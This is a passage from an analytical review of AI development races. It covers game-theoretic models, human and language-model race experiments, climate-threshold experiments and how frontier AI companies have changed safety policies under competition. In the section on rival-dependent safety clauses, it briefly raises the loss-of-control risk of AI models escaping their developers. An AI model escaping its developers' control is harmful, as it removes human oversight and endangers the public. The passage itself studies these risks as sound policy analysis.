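The loser's conduct also matters more if the race goes on. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to let both states' precautions affect the chance of disaster, as they would if the loser tested or used its own version of the technology. Each state then invests less in safety, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. If the rivals are fully hostile and do not know their capabilities, and both states' precautions count equally, each invests half as much in safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless investment was already at its maximum.

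### How far away the prize is

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) treats the distance to the end of the race as the main variable. The race takes *W* rounds of development. Developers share a benefit *b* from each round's products, and whoever finishes first wins a prize *B*. An unsafe developer spends nothing on precautions and moves *s* times as fast, but it has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever rivals are doing best rather than calculate an optimal strategy.

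If the prize is near, *B*/*W* is much larger than *b*, and the income from each round hardly counts. Two safe developers then each earn *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe ones each earn *s* times as much but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so safety is better for both when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

For safe conduct to spread by imitation, the risk has to be higher. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth *sB*/*W* per round if it avoids a setback, and the safe one gets none of it. Safety does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals only if 1/2 > (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2), or

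*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, these cutoffs are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose to be safe on their own. Below 33%, they do better on average by taking the risk. Between the two, they would all do better if all were safe, but they copy the winners and cut corners. Han and colleagues think regulation is worthwhile only in that middle range.

When the prize is far off, the benefit from each round determines whether safe or unsafe conduct dominates. In one example, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit is 4 per round. Spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the benefit, but over a million rounds it is worth only 0.01 per round. With a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe conduct dominates in the 100-round race and safe conduct dominates in the million-round race.

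Han and colleagues also include developers that start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. In a long race with weak monitoring, this conditional strategy resists unsafe rivals better than unconditional safety does. In a short race it doesn't change the cutoffs, because an unsafe developer can win the prize before retaliation does it much harm. The repeated game gives the same result for large prizes, but this model reaches it without assuming that developers reason about the future.

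The prize affects the choice between safe and unsafe conduct almost entirely through *B*/*W*, the prize divided by the expected distance to the end, so doubling that distance has about the same effect as halving the prize. A company may therefore rush because it expects an enormous prize in ten years or a modest one next year. Persuading it that the end is further away than it thought should reduce its urgency about as much as persuading it that the prize is smaller.

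A stranger recommendation is that governments should encourage risk-taking in some long races, where heavy monitoring makes developers take fewer risks than would benefit them. This follows from measuring welfare by the developers' own average payoff. A setback in the main model hurts only the developer that took the risk, and an extension spreads the harm among the other competitors, so neither version is a good guide to an accident that harms people outside the industry. Han and colleagues also note that they treat AGI as the product of one race, although it would probably require solving several problems on different timescales. They add that unsafe conduct, if detected, might lengthen the race.

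### Waiting to learn

A developer can also delay because the technology is becoming safer to use. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states, each with one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level each period. A state can wait, deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The race ends when a state deploys successfully or causes a disaster, and nobody knows in advance when that will be.

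In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, rivals can be safest when they are level. A laggard that is highly hostile to the leader and not too far behind gambles on a technology it barely understands, because it cannot win any other way. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it knows better, and the shared risk falls. A laggard that is less hostile or far weaker does not gamble, and in that case catching up raises the risk. Models in which a close race is always the most dangerous leave out this kind of learning.

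Making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their strongest version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both hold back while one is behind, and they use only the weaker version once they are level. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would remove the reason for holding back and raise the overall chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues find that this is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who may already be using their most dangerous versions.

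Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model respond to better safety in the opposite way because the improvement takes a different form. A rising threshold lets them advance further at no risk, so they lose less by holding back, whereas a smaller chance of disaster per attempt reduces the expected harm from being reckless. A safety technique that slightly reduces the risk of using models developers still don't understand could therefore do harm, while one that makes a whole level of capability safe should do good.

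In the basic model, the highest level of knowledge is perfectly safe, so the states have a definite point to wait for. When Stafford and colleagues remove that level, their results stay largely the same. Learning can thus restrain a race that has no safe end point, as long as today's technology becomes safer over time.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, especially when their technologies are similar, but may also hold back so that their rivals do the experimenting. A developer that lets a rival release first may therefore be leaving the danger to others rather than becoming more cautious.

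*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No outside authority has to enforce the pact. When technological dominance is very valuable, though, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

### What if nobody knows where the danger starts?

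Both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* know exactly where the safety threshold is and how large the hazard is beyond it. Real developers know neither and disagree about both. Joint pacing can fail even if only one firm is too optimistic. In the numerical example, a firm that puts the hazard at 4% would expect to gain from abandoning joint pacing, even if its rival puts the hazard at 10%. The proof that pacing fails below the lower cutoff uses only the departing firm's own payoffs, so the rival's more accurate estimate does not prevent the failure.

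Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models a race without a known threshold. The hazard comes from developing the technology, as if disaster strikes when the leading firm crosses a threshold whose location is unknown. Firms that stop before crossing it can safely keep their profits, but they cannot restart.

The firms can stop without knowing where the threshold is. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from pulling ahead of a level rival. That point can still be dangerous. In one example, each firm's technology raises the value of the market it can win by 30% per unit of time. The firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 if the market splits evenly whatever they do, but continue until it reaches 0.8 if their shares depend strongly enough on who is ahead. Not knowing the threshold is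 thus less of an obstacle to stopping than disagreeing about the hazard, which both papers assume does not occur.

The threshold also rises at the same speed *g* whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a similar fixed rate of safety learning and describes this as a limitation. If firms chose *g* themselves, each would have some reason to leave the work of raising the threshold to the other, since both benefit when it rises. Pacing might then be possible only at a speed that neither firm would accept.

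### More than two developers

Most of these models have two players. The main result on stopping in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of players if each firm sees every other firm stop. This condition is much harder to meet with many competitors. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them keep to it is 81% with two developers, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

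Han and colleagues find that adding teams widens the range of risks in which developers act unsafely against their common interest, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who can win. In a short race, the range in which developers voluntarily act safely disappears. Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competitors generally mean more haste, but they model races with an end. Stafford and colleagues find a partial exception. With three states and moderate hostility, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a single leader or a three-way tie.

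Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their two players could also represent the United States and China. This reduces the number of players only if each government can control the speed of all its companies.

### Developers that will not stop

The threat of retaliation and the reward for restraint both work only if a rival responds to incentives. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that may be "crazy", meaning it will never stop. A firm that stops first therefore risks losing its market while remaining exposed to the danger.

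When firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. Two rational firms almost always stop if trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, they may both stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Faster detection can backfire in that middle zone. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection strengthens the temptation by shortening the wait. In the worked example, racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average. When a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the two can agree to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster. If it arrives faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational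 rival will soon follow.

This is a real objection to the idea that more transparency always helps, but its practical importance is limited. In the example, speeding up the news does harm only when the news takes longer to arrive than a disaster does. Anyone designing an inspection system would presumably aim for faster news than that, and at those speeds more transparency lowers the trust required. Even with instant news, however, the firm still needs to think there is roughly a 5% chance that its rival would stop.

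Developers may also want something other than profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a company that took into account the harm to everyone else would pace at lower hazards than these models predict. A company that found a particular rival's success intolerable would behave more like the hostile states in Stafford and colleagues' model.

Profit-seeking firms that cooperate do not always choose the safest course either. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when a firm's gain from its own progress is large enough, two firms starting level with the safety threshold can both earn more than by pacing. They take turns racing ahead into danger while the other waits. This condition holds in the numerical example at a hazard of 10%, so even there an agreement that suits both firms may not keep either of them below the threshold.

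## Experiments with people and language models

Formal models assume that developers either work out their best move or copy whoever is winning. Real people may do neither, so several researchers have put volunteers, and more recently language models, into simplified races and recorded their choices.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the model by Han, Pereira and colleagues into a game for two people recruited online. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and paid slightly more per round. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and lasted nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

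At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 90% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

As in Han and colleagues' main model, one player's setback did not harm the other. The loser of the race also never faced a setback. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people weigh harm to others.

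Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the average points for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. When the maximum is 60% or 90%, the game is a stag hunt. At 60%, a player should choose Safe only if at least 68% confident that the rival will too, while at 90% only 3% confidence is needed. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% should therefore have made people much more careful.

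Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. They predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. Instead, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict whether they chose Unsafe.

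One likely reason is that players could cut corners just once, which was tempting at every level of risk in the experiment. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win by half a step. Even when the maximum chance of a setback was 90%, that one choice carried only a 10% chance. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, the smallest lead wins everything.

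Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% level after seeing the first results. Players at that level chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from each of the other two levels was only just significant (p = 0.049 for both, corrected for multiple comparisons). The comparison is also somewhat less reliable because they ran the three levels at different times and with different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players at the 10% level and 23% at the 60% level. Nationality did not predict choices, so this difference may not matter much, but the size of the risk had a small effect at most.

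### What came before an unsafe choice

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward. The table gives the main results from their fullest model. A positive coefficient means that players were more likely to choose Unsafe.

| What had happened | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's last choice was Unsafe | 0.607 | 0.002 |
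| The player was ahead, per step | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| The player's first choice was Unsafe | 0.217 | about 0.06 |
| The player's last choice was Unsafe | −0.193 | about 0.3 |

The first coefficient means that a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after the rival chose Unsafe. The second means that the same player would choose Unsafe about 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead.

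The effect of the rival's last move is the more believable of the two. It appears in every version of this analysis that includes the rival's moves, and people in other repeated games also tend to copy their opponents. But it shrank to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to about +0.2 per step, so the player in front was, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. Position had no significant effect in a simpler model that averages over these situations.

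It is hard to tell whether a lead makes players more cautious, partly because Unsafe choices put players ahead. Those inclined to take risks will therefore often lead, and their risk-taking can hide any caution that the lead produces. To separate the effect of leading from players' willingness to take risks, an experimenter would have to give some players a head start at random.

The experiment also had no condition in which people played alone. People who chose Unsafe 56% of the time in a race might have chosen it about as often without a rival, for the extra points or out of curiosity. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept the competition constant. Their results are consistent with competition making people reckless but can't confirm it.

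Standard theory also predicted behaviour poorly in this experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts that players who strongly favour the option with the highest payoff will choose Unsafe 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle risk and 2% at the highest. Among real players, the share of Unsafe choices ranged only from 64% to 56%. The model came close to these figures only when its players responded very weakly to payoffs and often switched strategy at random.

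### The same race with language models

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, which Fernández Domingos and Han wrote with ten colleagues in Vietnam, reported on the same game with seven language models in place of people. In the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe at very different rates:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
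| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human average, but the rival's last move, which was by far the best predictor of what people did next, hardly helped to predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

Each model's behaviour also varied less than people's. A program grouped the races by their sequence of moves and found 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the 10% maximum and almost never at 90%, which is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs and quite unlike how people played.

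The models' choices depended heavily on the prompt. In one variation, the prompt gave the company's executive one of six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no connection with behaviour. A language model told to play a bold executive is following an instruction, so its choices are poor evidence of what a bold executive would do.

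Language models also probably don't always understand the game. The researchers tested an older and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. The researchers published no such test for the seven models in the table, which are probably better at it.

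The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, though only with the two small OpenAI models:

| Number of players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% unsafe | 83.7% unsafe |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Most formal models predict that more rivals lead to more haste. Neither row of results rises steadily with group size, but this is a weak test of the prediction. There were only ten races for each combination of language model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. Any of these could have moved the rates by a few points.

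The bigger races showed why the effect of position is hard to interpret. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which is consistent with a fear of falling behind. When the prompt described a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suspect that the risk-takers were leading because they had already chosen Unsafe more often, which is the same problem as in the human data.

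### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Climate negotiators, like AI developers, do not know where serious danger begins or how bad it would be. Economists have studied this problem in experiments where groups must make sacrifices to avoid a shared disaster. These experiments provide evidence about how people act when the danger level is unknown, but they did not involve AI companies or a race.

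Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

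When the group needed exactly 150 chips, 15 from each student were enough, at a cost of €6 a head. Barrett and Dannenberg varied whether students knew the number of chips required and the size of the loss:

| Chips needed | Loss for each student | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
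| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation collapsed in every group when players did not know the threshold that would trigger it. Most of these groups bought so few chips that disaster was certain whatever threshold the computer drew.

The payoffs explain this. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 135 chips between them, the tenth student's last few chips decide whether everyone loses €15, so they are worth buying. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip earns, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty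 about the size of the loss doesn't change the calculation, because the average loss is still €15.

When the loss was fixed but the threshold was unknown, students proposed a higher group target than when they knew both, an average of 166 chips instead of 152, and each pledged slightly more. But 82% of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. When they knew both the threshold and the loss, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged. In a questionnaire, students said they had chosen their proposals partly to get others to contribute.

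The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. With a loss of €15, buying the last expensive chip pays only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 500 students, again in groups of ten, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups bought enough chips to be certain of avoiding disaster, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, all ten groups failed. The share of students who kept their pledges was 80% with the narrower range and 55% with the wider one.

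Barrett and Dannenberg predicted where this sharp change would come, but their students chose only once and knew the range from the start. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people in groups of six could contribute over ten rounds and see everyone's choices. The threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $108 and $132. This raised contributions and lowered the risk of disaster, though not reliably. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, was not enough. By that stage, groups may have fallen too far behind to recover, or their members may have stopped trusting each other.

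These results contrast with *Racing to Ruin*, in which firms can stop short of an unknown threshold because each further advance noticeably increases the danger and each firm sees the other stop. A student who buys chips has neither reassurance, since one chip barely changes the odds and most of the benefit goes to others. For AI, the unknown threshold is probably less of an obstacle to stopping if one company's restraint noticeably lowers the danger and its rivals can see that restraint. A company that thinks others will cross the threshold anyway is in a position more like the students'.

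Better science might help, but in these experiments it helped only when it was very precise. Nobody can say to within 10% how capable an AI model must be before it becomes dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that do not depend on the threshold, such as the trade restrictions that protected the ozone layer. Hurlstone and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, people contributed more when they faced even an unknown threshold than when there was none.

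### The role-play "Intelligence Rising"

Role-play gives players far more freedom. In "Intelligence Rising", four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies over an imagined decade or so. In each turn, a team takes two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research capacity. It can keep any of these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that transforms society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a final dice roll determines whether it is safe.

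*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators remember of 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Company teams often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator nearly always offered that choice. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the technology together, at least one usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

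Some teams paused development before reaching AGI, and those games often ended better. The best results came when teams saw the problem early, built trust and agreed on ways to check one another. Several teams often reached the final technology in the same turn, so there was no single winner.

These observations suggest things to test, such as whether a country that expects to lose an AI race becomes more likely to attack. They do not measure how likely such behavior is in reality, because the game builds in a race. Teams have set victory conditions, and the designers arranged for companies to outpace governments that fail to act. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. After a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each team whether it wants to cheat, which comes close to encouraging it. Players also have no reputation to protect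 after the game, which lasts about five hours.

The evidence also depends heavily on the three facilitators, who had all helped to design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They drew on written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked in AI or were training to, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. This makes it more striking that no team held back at the end, though such players may have been acting out the story they feared. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. An earlier account of the game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), presented it as a way to explore possible futures, educate players and find gaps in research, and the game seems well suited to those uses.

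### From a few pounds to billions

People who risk £2 online are in a very different position from companies that risk billions. Companies have boards, lawyers, investors and safety staff, and they take months over decisions that the players made in under two minutes. These differences could make companies either more or less careful than the players. People may gamble freely with £2 because losing it doesn't hurt, in which case companies would be more careful. But the players have no shareholders to satisfy and won't lose their jobs if a rival wins, so they may feel much less pressure than executives do.

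Small stakes matter less when an experiment tests a piece of reasoning than when it estimates a rate, so the 56% figure can't be used to predict how often AI companies will cut corners. Barrett and Dannenberg's results are more useful because the researchers changed one thing at a time, predicted the effect, and saw cooperation collapse where the theory predicted. Company managers can make the same calculations as the students, probably more carefully, so it is plausible that doubt about where danger begins weakens restraint among companies too. However, three companies that watch each other closely may cooperate better than ten strangers.

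Fernández Domingos and Han's findings need more caution because the best of them came from searching the data after the original predictions had failed. People's tendency to answer an unsafe move with one of their own is at least familiar from other games, and the threat of retaliation depends on it. A repeat of the experiment with a setback that ruined both players would be closer to the AI case.

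None of these experiments compared races with a known end to races without one. Fernández Domingos and Han hid the last round from every pair, so their data cannot show whether hiding it made anyone more careful. The theory of repeated games predicts that it would, and researchers could test this mostly by telling half the pairs in advance when their race will stop.

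## How companies have behaved under competition

AI developers have bought more computing power every year, and one has withdrawn a safety promise because of what its rivals might do. But customers, investors and cheaper chips also push companies to go faster, so this behavior is only indirect evidence of the effects of competition.

### Spending and its causes

Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure was about 90 times as large in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2023. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025.

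Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in OpenAI's computing power. Over two years, they let the same budget buy roughly 2.2 times as much. The remaining growth, nearly eightfold, required more spending.

A company without rivals might have raised much of that money too. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row while preparing to sell shares. The sale in November raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the largest initial public offering ever. A monopolist with such customers and investors would also buy many chips. Loury's model of research even predicts that a firm spends less when it has more rivals. But AI customers and investors can move to whichever company is ahead, and the fear of losing them is a large part of the rivalry.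 Spending has grown as one would expect in a race, but it could have grown in much the same way during a boom with a single supplier.

### Releases close together

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*) and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, dates Google's Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. All three leading American companies thus released a new model within ten days.

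This could be a coincidence, though not a very likely one. If each company released a model every 75 days, at times unrelated to the others, all three releases would fall within nine days of each other in about 4% of cycles. With a release every 40 days, the figure is about 15%. The cluster is mild evidence that the dates are connected, but that doesn't require the companies to be reacting to one another. They may receive new chips at about the same time, or all want to finish before the end of the year. Showing that a rival's release moved a date would require a schedule that the company had fixed before it knew about the release.

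OpenAI has given a technical reason for releasing models more often. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for handling severe risks, says that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A company without rivals could also have released models more often, but it would have had less reason to release each improvement as soon as it was ready.

### No company without rivals to compare

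Measuring how rivalry affects a developer would require comparing it with the same developer, at the same time, without rivals, which nobody can observe. More data on spending and release dates would not solve this problem, because all of it would come from companies that have rivals.

No available comparison isolates the effect of competition. A company may have had fewer competitors in an earlier year, but it also had weaker models, fewer customers and less to be careful about. Comparing a leader with a company that is behind raises a problem that Fernández Domingos and Han also had in their experiment. A leader may be careful because it is ahead, or something else, such as more money or better staff, may both put it ahead and affect how careful it is.

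A sudden event that affected only one company would be better evidence. If a court stopped one developer from training models for six months and its rivals then began to test theirs for longer, that would suggest competition had been shortening their tests, although the rivals might instead be afraid of the same court. Internal documents could also help if they recorded why managers had changed a date or dropped a test.

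The most direct evidence available is what companies have written about their rivals in their safety policies. It is imperfect, because a company that wants to go faster anyway could justify doing so by saying that its competitors would not stop.

### Testing time and safety documents

In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. But the length of a review is a poor measure of its quality, because automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks.

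OpenAI designed its testing with faster releases in mind. The *Preparedness Framework* requires automated tests of every covered model before release. A group of OpenAI's leaders then decides whether to request a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model. The group can approve a model without one if its automated results are below a preset level. This saves time without lowering the standard only if the automated tests catch what a deep dive would have caught.

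Anthropic's record shows that a fast schedule can also make tests worse. In the published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days late under the policy. Some of its tests also left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts at a problem. Anthropic responded in October 2024 by extending the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also let a model change for twice as long between them.

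Neither lapse is significant, and OpenAI's latest release came with a safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and has the same date as the model.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival did without them.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
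|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | A rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | A rival has passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to, and poses a serious risk to the world |
| Limit on added risk | Relaxing must not meaningfully increase the overall risk | Anthropic expects its own addition to the risk to be small |
| Minimum standard | Safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's | None |
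| Duties | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change and share evidence | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everybody and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This argument is reasonable for misuse, because one model's refusal to help a terrorist with a weapon achieves less if another model will help. It is much weaker for loss of control, because two models that might escape their developers are more dangerous than one. A rival's carelessness is therefore no reason to guard a second model less well. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers AI self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber risks.

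Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but the clause's conditions make it stricter than the criticism might suggest. OpenAI wrote that it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. That rule stops OpenAI from undercutting the least careful company, but the least careful company can still set the level. Suppose three developers have safeguards worth 9, 8 and 3 on an invented ten-point scale. With such a clause, the first two could drop to just above 3, and if the third then fell to 2, they could drop again to just above 2.

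The limit on added risk has a similar weakness. Five developers might each decide that one extra percentage point of risk is not a meaningful increase, but together they would add five points.

A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a looser clause than OpenAI's. Anthropic could have used it based on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that something has already happened. Acting on forecasts about rivals can start the race that a company was worried about.

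### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made a much stronger promise in the main text of the same policy. If a model in training became as capable as one that required tighter security, the company would pause training until that security was in place. Since 2023, it had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

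Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

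This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety rule at a frontier developer, because the company gave competition as its reason. The company also changed the rule before the competition it described had forced it to.

In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons, including that governments had been slow to act and that some of the strictest safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to implement. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". It had also proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results,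 and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results are ready.

The trouble with thresholds fits the climate experiments, in which cooperation collapsed when students did not know where the disaster would begin. A company that promises to stop at a danger threshold has the same problem, because it cannot prove to its rivals, or even to itself, that it has reached the threshold. The company would also bear all the losses from stopping.

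The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Anthropic's board could change it, the footnote allowed lower safeguards if a rival had none, and the company could use temporary measures while it worked to put the required ones in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make commitments it will not keep. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That seems the more serious problem, because employees and rivals could point to a written promise to pause, even one that was easy to revise.

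### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's new policy still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on what its competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, defined roughly as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until it can match them. If only one competitor finds a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

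These promises follow the same logic as *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. But Anthropic has not promised any delay if several developers are close together and even one of them is careless, which is the most dangerous situation in that model. The best American models were about four months apart in November 2026, so this is not a remote possibility.

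The promise to match careful competitors is more useful. If every developer made it and could verify the others' behavior, mutual caution would be stable, as in a stag hunt. But Anthropic's promise requires strong evidence that all of its relevant competitors are being careful, so a single secretive competitor would release Anthropic from it.

Readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances, and in April the company clarified that it could do so whenever it saw fit. This changes little, since a company was always free to pause, and rivals can't rely on it to pause just because it may. The July 2026 version still included the appendix on competitors.

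### The case for a careful developer at the frontier

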